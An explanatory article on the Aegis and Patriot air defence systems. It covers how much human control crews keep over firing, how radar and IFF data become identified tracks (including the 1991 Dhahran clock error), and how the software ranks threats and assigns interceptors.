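# Aegis and Patriot: automated air defence and human control over firing

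## What are Aegis and Patriot, and what does human control over firing mean?

Aegis and Patriot are American air defence systems. Aegis operates from warships and Patriot from trucks on land. Both use radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, identify them, and guide interceptor missiles to them. They can do most of this without human help, and in some modes all of it, including the firing. Crews have shot down aircraft by mistake with both systems. USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024. There were people at the consoles in each case, and what they could have done to prevent the shot depends on how the systems divide the work between crew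 and computer.

### The two systems

The US Navy developed Aegis in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, surface vessels and submarines, and first deployed it in 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). Many Aegis ships can now intercept ballistic missiles as well, after changes to their software and interceptors. Aegis cruisers and destroyers also protect the aircraft carriers and amphibious ships they sail with, as Watermolen explains in the Navy article *The shield of the fleet* (2025).

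Aegis is built around a radar called SPY, whose flat panels steer their beams electronically. It can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The radar sends its data to a set of computers called command and decision, which the Navy regards as the core of the system. Other computers calculate when and where an interceptor can meet its target. The missiles are stored in vertical cells below the deck.

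The crew fights from the combat information centre, a room of consoles inside the ship. The captain commands there when present, and a tactical action officer directs the ship's sensors and weapons on the captain's behalf. Other sailors have narrower jobs. *Division Officer Training*, an older Navy text that is not specific to Aegis, lists an air tracker, an identification operator and a supervisor who is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information. In a carrier group, one ship also houses the air defence commander, who tracks everything in the sky around the group and can call on all the group's air defences. Cruisers traditionally took that role because they have larger combat information centres, but destroyers are taking it over as the cruisers retire, according to The War Zone's *Older Destroyers Taking On Navy Air Defense Commander Role*.

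More than 120 ships carry Aegis, according to *Aegis Combat System*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The page lists the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Spain, Norway and Canada as users. Aegis is also installed at two sites on land, in Poland and Romania, for defence against ballistic missiles.

Patriot defends a particular place, such as an air base, a port or a headquarters. The US Army activated its first Patriot battalion in 1982, intending it to shoot down high-performance aircraft. The system now also engages drones, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). A battery has a radar, a generator truck, several launchers and an engagement control station. The radar reaches beyond 100 kilometres and, like SPY, can track more than 100 objects.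 The launchers can stand some distance away. Each holds 4 to 16 interceptors, depending on the type, and can be ready to fire in under nine seconds. Older interceptors explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 type is built to collide with it.

The engagement control station is a truck-mounted shelter that normally holds three people. White's Air Force article, *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, lists them as a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The officer authorises a shot and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019). The battalion headquarters above the batteries has its own truck-mounted shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant watch a wider picture and pass orders down. A Patriot shot can therefore involve two small crews in different places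 looking at different screens.

Eighteen countries operate Patriot, according to the *Patriot* page of CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Congressional Research Service lists 19 foreign governments that own the system or have been part of proposed American sales, including Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan. The list does not separate deliveries from pending orders.

Both systems follow the same steps from detection to firing. The radar detects an object, and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, course, speed and height. The computer and crew then classify the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile homing on the radar. They also identify it as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, partly with IFF, a coded radio signal sent to the aircraft's transponder to request a reply. If the track looks like a threat and the orders in force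 allow a shot, the system assigns a weapon and computes where the interceptor should meet the target. Then a person fires or, in an automatic mode, the computer does.

### Why the work went to computers

Large raids prompted efforts to automate air defence before fast missiles did. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, traces American efforts to the kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic bombers over the United States. In the late 1950s, a continental network called SAGE began to combine reports from many radars, generate tracks by computer and show its operators which defences were within range. The Navy started work on a smaller version for ships in 1956. In these early systems, computers processed the information about a raid, which grows with every aircraft,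 but people still gave the order to engage.

Missiles that fly just above the waves put pressure on the decision as well. The earth's curve hides such a missile until it is close, however good the radar. A standard approximation gives the distance at which a radar can first see it:

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 84 seconds.

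The crew cannot spend all 84 seconds thinking. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with time for a second shot if the first misses. Suppose also that their interceptors average 750 metres per second and that confirming a miss takes ten seconds. These round figures, chosen for illustration, give the following timetable.

| Seconds after the missile appears | Distance from the ship | Event |
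|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 km | The missile comes over the radar horizon |
| 37 | 14 km | Last moment to launch the first interceptor |
| 51 | 10 km | The first interceptor arrives and misses |
| 61 | 7 km | The ship launches the second interceptor |
| 67 | 5 km | The second interceptor arrives |
| 84 | 0 km | Impact, if both have missed |

So tracking, classification, identification and the decision to fire have to fit into about 37 seconds. Doubling the antenna height to 30 metres adds only about 22 seconds, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the height. A missile at three times the speed leaves 28 seconds from horizon to impact, too few for this timetable. An aircraft or another ship that sees the missile earlier can give the defending ship more time, if its report arrives and is matched to the right track.

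Recent combat provides real figures to compare with these. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a CBS television report, Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason said his ship could see anti-ship ballistic missiles fired from Yemen one to two minutes before they arrived, which left the captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide. These missiles arrive from high above at about five times the speed of sound, so the horizon formula does not apply to them, but the captain similarly has at most a quarter of the warning time to decide. The captain of USS Carney gave a similar figure of 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish, as Nieberg reported in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (2024). The CBS report also mentions another destroyer that stopped a cruise missile with its last-resort gun when the missile was a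 mile away, which is a little over five seconds of flight at 300 metres per second.

Patriot crews face similar time limits. A tactical control officer told White that operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage. All of these accounts are officers' descriptions to journalists or military writers, and none is a measurement, but they agree that the time available is a matter of seconds.

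### In the loop, on the loop, and autonomous

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role in the firing sequence. Under in-the-loop control, the system waits for a person to act before it fires. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the system fires by itself unless a person watching it intervenes. Under full autonomy, once people have switched the weapon on, it selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to stop it.

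Weapons with full autonomy in this sense have existed for decades and can be simple. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Anchored to the seabed, it listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo without human approval. The risk of a mistake was low because almost nothing else moves at those depths, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. A design that would be tolerable under those conditions could be reckless in an air defence battery, because civilian aircraft or the army's own returning aircraft may be flying nearby.

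Aegis and Patriot can each operate with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode the crew selects. Work classes both as "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", because in their automatic modes people activate the system and it then picks the targets. "Autonomous" here includes weapons that a person supervises, so it is broader than full autonomy. Air defence crews also say a battery is operating autonomously when it has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander must decide alone, even though a person may still control every shot.

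### Who may permit a shot

The person at the console can rarely decide to fire on personal judgement, because rules of engagement are orders that state when forces may use their weapons and against what targets. These rules normally preserve a right of self-defence, so a crew that believes it is under attack can often fire without the permission it would otherwise need.

Engagement authority is the right to order or permit a particular shot, and it belongs to a named commander or headquarters. In US practice it starts with the commander of the whole joint force, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it further down. The level can differ by type of target. Authority over enemy aircraft usually stays with a senior headquarters, which has more information about where friendly aircraft are flying. For ballistic missiles, the firing unit commonly holds the authority,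 because asking a higher headquarters could take longer than the missile's flight.

Headquarters can use this authority in two ways, which closely resemble control in the loop and on the loop, with the battery in place of the machine. Under centralised control, the battery must ask permission to fire at each track. Under decentralised control, it can fire without asking, while headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. A battery in automatic mode under decentralised control therefore has two layers of supervisors, each of which must notice a mistake to stop it.

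Weapons control status is a standing instruction that sets how sure a crew must be of a target's identity before firing. "Weapons free" allows the crew to fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" allows it to fire only at targets identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a formal order. If a broken transponder leaves an aircraft unidentified, the crew may fire at it under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". A commander who chooses a looser status lets fewer attackers through but puts more friendly aircraft at risk.

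In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) allows commanders to pass engagement authority down as far as the leader of a short-range missile team when an air battle intensifies. Under the manual, commanders cannot delegate responsibility, so they remain accountable for what their subordinates decide.

### Formal and effective control

All these arrangements give somebody formal control, meaning the recognised power to permit, refuse or stop a shot. Effective control, the ability to use that power well, also requires enough time to act, information that could reveal a mistake, and enough understanding of the system to know when to doubt it.

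Time is the easiest of these to estimate, and judging by the figures above, there can be very little of it. Information is harder to judge from outside. An operator may have a screen full of data but only one piece of evidence, if the symbol, the speed and the recommended shot all come from the same faulty track. To catch the fault, the operator needs independent evidence, such as a flight plan, a visual sighting or a call from another unit. The Patriot officer whom White interviewed described relying heavily on higher headquarters to avoid firing on friendly aircraft and to rule out false tracks. A battery that loses its communications can still fire, but its crew is much less able to judge whether it should.

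*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is mainly concerned with operators' understanding. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. American air defence systems have long been required to have "positive human control", which, Hawley writes, nobody has clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials would declare the requirement met even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to. Hawley doubts that even good training solves the problem, because supervisors must stay vigilant for long periods and maintain a broad grasp of the situation, and people are bad at both.

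Work is more confident than Hawley and stresses that both systems can return quickly to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Work describes what the design permits and Hawley describes what crews manage to do with it. But a quick return to manual control helps only if someone has recognised the need for it, and on this point Hawley's objection seems stronger to me.

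People also exercise control before any target appears, when they choose the mode, set the conditions for automatic fire, set the weapons control status and decide which headquarters will watch which battery. They can spend hours on these choices and use far more information than a crew has during an attack. A supervisor who has limited automatic fire to fast missiles from one direction may have more effective control than an operator who approves each shot in nine seconds on the computer's advice. A watching headquarters can stop a mistaken shot when the battery's crew hasn't noticed the mistake, if the headquarters' data come from different sensors and its order arrives in time.

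A Patriot operator keeps formal control even after launch because, as Hawley notes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. In the ship's timetable above, the first interceptor flies for about 13 seconds. An operator who already doubts the track could stop the shot in a similar interval, but one who has just accepted the computer's classification would have to be looking for new evidence and find it within those seconds.

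## How do radar returns and other signals become an identified track?

Each symbol on an Aegis or Patriot screen is an estimate. Software uses a series of radar echoes to estimate where an object is and how it is moving. It then matches reports from other sensors to the object and classifies the object by type and by which side it belongs to. An operator with ten seconds to decide sees only the result, so an error at any stage can produce a track that looks normal.

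### From echo to track

SPY and the Patriot radar are phased arrays, whose panels hold thousands of small antenna elements. All the elements transmit the same radio wave, but the radar shifts its timing slightly from one element to the next, so the waves add up in one direction and largely cancel in the others. Changing the shifts turns the beam within microseconds while the panel stays still. The radar can therefore point the beam at an object again immediately, without waiting for an antenna to rotate back to it.

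The echo's delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from a distance of ct/2. A delay of one thousandth of a second means the object is 150 kilometres away. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and elevation, and the change in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar.

Rain, birds, waves and noise in the receiver also produce signals, so the radar ignores anything below a set strength. Raising this threshold reduces false detections but also hides small targets. If a radar checks a million small volumes of sky every second, and noise crosses the threshold in one check out of a million, it makes one false detection per second on average. The software therefore waits for further echoes from places a real target could plausibly have reached before it opens a track. Small drones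 are harder to pick out because they can be as slow and faint as birds. The Navy now uses machine learning to help filter out clutter, according to Watermolen.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the clearest public description of the next step. While searching, the Patriot radar of that time processed echoes from the whole beam. When an echo looked like a target, the computer calculated where the object should appear next and marked out a region around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed the target. The radar then processed only the part of the beam inside the gate, which reduced the computer's work and kept neighbouring objects out of the track.

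The measured position never quite agrees with the predicted one, because measurements contain noise and aircraft manoeuvre. Engineers call the rule for combining the two a filter. One of the simplest, the alpha-beta filter, takes four lines:

predicted range = last range + speed × T

residual = measured range − predicted range

new range = predicted range + α × residual

new speed = old speed + (β / T) × residual

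Here T is the time between looks, and α and β set how much weight a new measurement gets. For example, if an aircraft is 40,000 metres away and approaching at 250 metres per second, and the radar looks every 2 seconds, the filter predicts a range of 39,500 metres at the next look. The next echo comes from 39,440 metres, so the residual is −60 metres. If the gate extends 200 metres either side of the prediction, the echo falls inside it. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, the filter then moves the track to 39,470 metres and raises the closing speed to 256 metres per second. The next gate is centred on 38,958 metres.

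Low values of α and β give smooth tracks that respond late to a manoeuvre. Suppose the same filter follows the height of an aircraft descending at 50 metres per second that suddenly levels off. Three looks (six seconds) later, the track is about 60 metres too low and still shows a descent of 15 metres per second. Higher values shorten the lag but let in more noise, so a level aircraft may seem to climb and dive. Military systems commonly use more elaborate filters, such as the Kalman filter, which recalculates the weights at each look from the estimated uncertainty of the track and of the measurement. These filters still have to balance lag against noise, and the rate of descent on an operator's screen is a calculated figure that may be some seconds out of date.

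### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud short-range ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. The GAO found that the battery's range gate had shifted so far that its radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong place.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a position, the software had to convert the count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. The computer was a 1970s design whose registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths, and the error had grown to

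3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

So the computer had 359,999.6567 seconds where it should have had 360,000. The GAO worked out how far this would move the gate from a Scud after different running times:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

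Army officials told the GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. If that shift, 137 metres, was half the gate's width, the gate was about 275 metres across. After 100 hours its centre was two and a half gate widths from the missile. The table assumes a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the GAO gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres, still enough to put the Scud well outside the gate.

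*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) points out that the rounding error cannot be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which is harmless. Skeel, a computer scientist, made further inquiries and found that programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had written a more accurate conversion routine. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they had inserted it in only some of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a rounded time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled. For two pulses a tenth of a second apart, 360,000.1 minus 359,999.6567 gives 0.4433 seconds instead of 0.1, and the prediction runs a third of a second ahead of the missile.

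Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to run for a few hours before moving, but in Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and ran for days. On 11 February the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the gate after eight hours. American commanders had no such data because they had decided against attaching recorders to their own batteries, fearing that these might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

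*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the disaster to the distance between software developers and soldiers. Specialists knew of the fault and had a patch, but did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The GAO reports the same assumption, but attributes the software's late delivery to wartime transport. I think the vague warning was the worse lapse, because the project office could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data and sent it to crews in a message without waiting for transport.

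The crew never had a track to approve or reject, so neither automatic nor semi-automatic mode would have helped them. Even a correct gate might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### Matching reports from several sensors

Several sensors often report the same object: the ship's radar, its IFF equipment, its passive receivers and the radars of other ships and aircraft. Aegis's command and decision computers merge these reports into a single track file. For much of the system's history, the SPY radar supplied most of the data. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that newer versions fuse data from many more sources, and that a ship can engage a target using data from sensors it does not carry.

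Before comparing two reports, the software has to express them in the same coordinates and for the same moment. It then checks whether they are close enough to concern one object, given how uncertain each of them is. A common test for a single coordinate is

d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. Suppose one ship places an aircraft 10,000 metres east of a reference point, with a typical error of 100 metres, and another places it at 10,400 metres, with an error of 150. Then d is 400/180, or about 2.2. If the software accepts anything below 3, it treats the reports as one aircraft. It can then average them, giving more weight to the more precise report, which yields 10,123 metres with an error of about 83. The fused position is more precise than either report, provided that the two are independent. If the second ship had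 built its report partly from the first ship's data, the average would count the same evidence twice and the stated error would be too small.

Matching often fails because a sensor is misaligned. If a ship's heading reference is off by one degree, every object it reports at 100 kilometres appears about 1.7 kilometres to one side of its true position. The test then finds no match, and the network shows two aircraft where there is one. A clock error of one second shifts an airliner's reported position by about 250 metres. Duplicates are dangerous because one track may be identified as friendly while the other has no identity, and a crew that fires at the unidentified track may hit the friendly aircraft.

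A looser test produces fewer duplicates but more of other mistakes. Two aircraft flying close together may become one track. When two aircraft cross, the echo from each can fall inside the other's gate, and the tracks may swap. The screen may look normal after a swap because both tracks still have believable positions and speeds, but any identity assigned earlier by a crew or from an IFF reply is now on the wrong aircraft.

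To limit these errors, units compare the positions they each measure for the same object and calculate a correction. They have to repeat this as ships turn and navigation errors build up. When two data networks carry the same aircraft, the software must also match tracks across the networks. If this fails, two consoles can show different identities for the aircraft. A wrong identity can also spread through a network that is working correctly, so that several ships display the same mistake, which may look like confirmation.

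### Link 16, Cooperative Engagement Capability and IBCS

Link 16 is the radio network through which American and allied ships, aircraft and air defence units exchange tracks. Normally the unit with the best data on an object reports its track number, position, course, speed and identity. The others receive this report but not the radar measurements behind it. Participants also broadcast their own positions and identities, so a working terminal on an aircraft is good evidence that it is friendly. The tracks take up little radio capacity but are usually too coarse and infrequent to guide an interceptor. The network is long established, and the Navy is still buying terminals for it. Seapower's *Data Link Solutions Awarded $248M Navy Contract to Deliver Tactical Radio System* (2026) reported an order for hundreds more in January.

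Cooperative Engagement Capability, or CEC, is a Navy network that shares the radar and IFF measurements themselves. Processors aboard the participating ships and aircraft combine these measurements into tracks precise enough for firing, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. A ship can engage a low-flying missile that is still below the ship's radar horizon if an aircraft overhead is measuring the missile's position. The units need a line of sight to each other and exchange far more data than they would over Link 16.

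CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but in March 2026 DOT&E still lacked the data to judge how effective it is when used with a recent version of Aegis. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard the cruiser USS Chosin had shortened a test in 2025. The Navy expects to finish testing the existing versions in fiscal year 2028 and plans to begin operational tests of a successor, Block II, in fiscal year 2027.

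In the original Patriot design, a battery's launchers depend on that battery's own radar. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot radars, smaller Sentinel radars, launchers and command posts to one network, so that a launcher can fire on data from a radar elsewhere. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) gives the guiding principle as "any sensor, best weapon". Williams, who is technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, says the network reroutes data when some of its parts are lost.

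By April 2026 Williams was describing IBCS as fielded. The Defense Post's *Northrop Grumman Accelerates IBCS Delivery for the US Army* reported that full-rate production had begun in November 2025. In EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025), the manufacturer described the first live firing with production hardware and said that units were on their way to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. An official had earlier told Defense Daily that the Army would equip the first three battalions in fairly quick succession, depending on when each returned from deployment.

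Independent evidence on IBCS is more limited than the announcements about it. Faulty simulation tools delayed a further operational test, which the Army began in June 2025 and expected to finish by March 2026. DOT&E planned to issue its assessment only in classified form. It publicly criticised a new radar for Patriot and IBCS, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, which covers all directions at once. In 2024 tests the prototypes were unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away, and DOT&E called the radar "not currently suitable".

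Sharing measurements gives crews earlier warning and more precise tracks, but it also makes them more dependent on sensors whose faults they cannot inspect. A Patriot crew may know when its own radar is behaving oddly but not when a radar 50 kilometres away is.

### What kind of object, and whose?

Classification relies mainly on how an object moves. After its engine stops, a ballistic missile above most of the atmosphere follows a curve determined by its speed and gravity. A Scud also travels at about five times the speed of sound, much faster than any fighter. The strength and form of the radar echo can also help, because they depend on the object's size and shape. In 1991, Patriot also used its range gate for classification, treating an object's presence where a Scud should be as confirmation that it was one.

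Anti-radiation missiles are harder to recognise. Aircraft launch them, so they appear at the heights where aircraft fly, and a fast jet descending towards a battery can resemble a missile diving at the battery's radar. Because of this overlap, broader classification criteria will catch more missiles but also misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

Identification requires evidence beyond how an aircraft flies, because a friendly F-16 and a hostile one fly alike. IFF provides some of this evidence. Flight corridors provide more, because commanders assign friendly aircraft routes, heights and speeds, and airliners follow published airways. Passive receivers can also compare an aircraft's radar and radio emissions with a library of known equipment. The point of origin may help if sensors detected the aircraft taking off or the computer can project a missile's path back to its launch site.

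All of this evidence can mislead. Airliners leave late, and an attacker can fly along an airway. A pilot can switch off a radar. Countries on opposite sides may operate the same type of aircraft, and some airfields serve both airliners and fighters.

The kind of object also affects how much identification takes place, because nobody expects a ballistic missile to answer an IFF query or keep to a corridor. If the software wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003, the crew may treat it as hostile without making the usual checks for aircraft.

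### How IFF works, and why silence is ambiguous

The IFF set that asks the question, called the interrogator, transmits on one frequency, and the transponder replies on another. The delay and direction of the reply show roughly where it came from, which allows the software to attach it to a track. There are several kinds of question, called modes:

| Mode | Users | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
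| 1 | Military | A short code, usually for the mission |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for the aircraft or its unit |
| 3/A | Civil and military | A four-digit code from air traffic control |
| C | Civil and military | The aircraft's pressure altitude |
| S | Mainly civil | The aircraft's individual address and other data |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | Proof that the transponder holds the right key |
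| 5 | Military, encrypted | The same proof under newer encryption, with an individual number and, in some replies, a position |

The older unencrypted modes provide weak proof of identity, because anyone with a suitable transponder can send a false code. Mode 4 solved this with secret keys, which military forces change regularly. The interrogator sends an encrypted challenge, and only a transponder with the current key can reply correctly. But the reply does not identify the aircraft that sent it, and replies can overlap when several aircraft answer together. An operator or computer can then attach a genuine reply to the wrong track. The unencrypted modes carry the same risk. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes associated a military code with an airliner that was not sending it.

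Mode 5 has stronger encryption than Mode 4 and a signal that is harder to jam or imitate. Transponders vary the delay before they reply, which reduces overlaps, and the individual number and position help the software match a reply to its track. Mode 5 also includes a last-chance question for use just before firing, which a transponder can answer even when the pilot has left it on standby. American forces set 2020 as the date for completing the change from Mode 4. During the change, both the interrogator and the aircraft need working equipment and matching keys, and a friendly aircraft with only Mode 4 cannot answer an interrogator that uses only Mode 5.

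A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an out-of-date key. Its wing may block the signal in a turn, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or the interrogator may be faulty.

The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile also depends on how many friendly and hostile aircraft are flying. Suppose there are 98 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile ones, that 3 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply, and that the hostile ones never reply. On average, about 2.9 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile ones will be silent, so a silent aircraft is friendly about 60 per cent of the time, even though the equipment works in 97 cases out of 100. If there were equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, a silent one would be hostile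 about 97 per cent of the time.

A second piece of evidence can change the odds considerably. Suppose 90 per cent of friendly aircraft and 10 per cent of hostile ones are inside the corridors assigned to friendly aircraft. A silent aircraft inside a corridor is then friendly about 93 per cent of the time, and one outside is hostile about 86 per cent of the time. But the calculation assumes that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder is no more likely than any other to leave its corridor. An electrical fault or battle damage can disable the transponder and also force the pilot to take the shortest way home, outside the corridor, so a friendly aircraft that fails one check is more likely to fail the other.

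### What is not public

The methods above are standard engineering, but exactly how each system applies them is not public. Neither the armed forces nor the manufacturers publish the detection thresholds, filters, current gate sizes or rules for matching tracks. The exact criteria Patriot now uses to distinguish an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile are secret, as are the signal libraries and IFF keys. The order of precedence for conflicting evidence is also secret, for example when an aircraft gives no IFF reply but is flying in a friendly corridor.

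The criteria are secret for practical reasons, since an enemy who knew them could design a missile that flies like an airliner. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how often either system misidentifies an aircraft. Test results could provide some of this information, but DOT&E puts its main findings on IBCS in classified reports. The Pentagon has also removed the public links to DOT&E's annual reports, calling this a security measure, although the files remained on its website for a time, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The GAO's account of Dhahran is unusually detailed because Congress asked for an investigation, and it describes how the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War.

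## How do the systems recommend a shot, and what must a person do before it is fired?

Once a track is identified, the computer ranks it against the other threats and recommends an interceptor. The crew's remaining work depends on the mode and on what people have already set the computer to protect. On Aegis ships, people also write the conditions under which the system fires.

### Ranking the threats

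Distance is a poor guide to urgency because threats move at such different speeds. A better measure is the time left before the object arrives, but many objects in the sky are not coming towards the defender at all. A straight-line forecast covers both points. If r is the track's position relative to the place under defence and v is its velocity, then

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + v t|

Here t is the time until the object's closest approach and d is its distance at that moment. If d is close to zero, t is the time to impact. Suppose a battery is following three tracks:

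| Track | Distance now | Speed | Time to closest approach | Distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 120 km | 2,000 m/s | 60 s | 0 km |
| Aircraft | 22 km | 250 m/s | 80 s | 10 km |
| Cruise missile | 30 km | 300 m/s | 100 s | 0 km |

The ballistic missile is the farthest away but will arrive first. The aircraft is the nearest and will reach its closest point before the cruise missile hits, but on its present course it will pass 10 kilometres to one side. A ranking that uses both the time to the closest point and the distance at that point would therefore put the ballistic missile first, the cruise missile second and the aircraft last.

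The forecast assumes that no object will turn. The aircraft could turn towards the battery or launch a missile from 10 kilometres away, so a sensible ranking would have to allow for what each kind of object can do. An airliner whose route crosses a ship's position would rank too high on these figures alone, because its closest approach is near zero. These figures estimate how dangerous an object would be if it were hostile, but provide almost no evidence that it is.

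Ranking tracks by urgency can make a classification error worse. If the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile diving at the radar, the track's classification, short time to impact and small miss distance put it at the top of the list. The crew then has less time to check it than any other track.

The point where a ballistic missile will land is fairly predictable, so the computer can compare it with a list of defended assets, such as ports, airfields and headquarters, and disregard missiles that will land in empty country. Commanders draw up the list. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a manual from 1997, advised planners to keep defended assets within 20 kilometres of a battery if the threat included ballistic missiles, and within 30 if it consisted only of aircraft. When defending only against ballistic missiles, crews were to engage aircraft only if higher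 authority ordered it and it did not distract them from the missiles. The manual also warned that the radar picks up aircraft at shorter range while it is searching for ballistic missiles, so a planner's choice of mission affected which aircraft the system could track.

### Assigning interceptors

Operations researchers have studied the next step since the 1950s under the name of the weapon-target assignment problem. The standard version chooses the assignment that minimises

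Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ, the value of target i, is the harm it would do if it got through. pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j destroys target i, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such interceptors fired at it. The product is the target's chance of surviving all the interceptors fired at it, and the sum is the harm the defender should expect. The defender cannot use more interceptors of any type than it has.

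Suppose three missiles are heading for a port, an airfield and a supply depot, which planners have valued at 100, 60 and 20. The battery has four identical interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. The first interceptor sent against the port missile reduces the expected harm by 70. A second helps only if the first misses, which happens 30 per cent of the time, so it reduces the expected harm by a further 0.3 × 70, or 21.

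| Missile aimed at | Value | Harm removed by first interceptor | By second | By third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 100 | 70 | 21 | 6.3 |
| Airfield | 60 | 42 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Depot | 20 | 14 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The four largest gains are 70, 42, 21 and 14, so the best plan sends two interceptors at the port missile and one at each of the others. Expected harm falls from 180 to 33. But the plan depends on the values the planners assigned. If they had given the depot 17 instead of 20, its first interceptor would have been worth only 11.9, less than a second one for the airfield, and the depot would have been left undefended. A staff officer could set the depot's value weeks before the raid without seeing it as a decision about whom to defend.

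Picking the largest gain each time works here because the interceptors are identical, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose interceptor X has an 80 per cent chance against target A and 70 per cent against target B, while Y has 70 per cent against A but only 20 per cent against B. A is worth 100 and B is worth 90. The best single shot is X at A, but this leaves Y for B, and the expected harm is 20 + 72 = 92. Sending Y at A and X at B reduces it to 30 + 27 = 57. The computer therefore has to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly. Twenty different interceptors and ten targets allow 10²⁰ assignments, and a machine checking a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all. Practical methods use shortcuts to find a good plan in time, although it may not be the best one.

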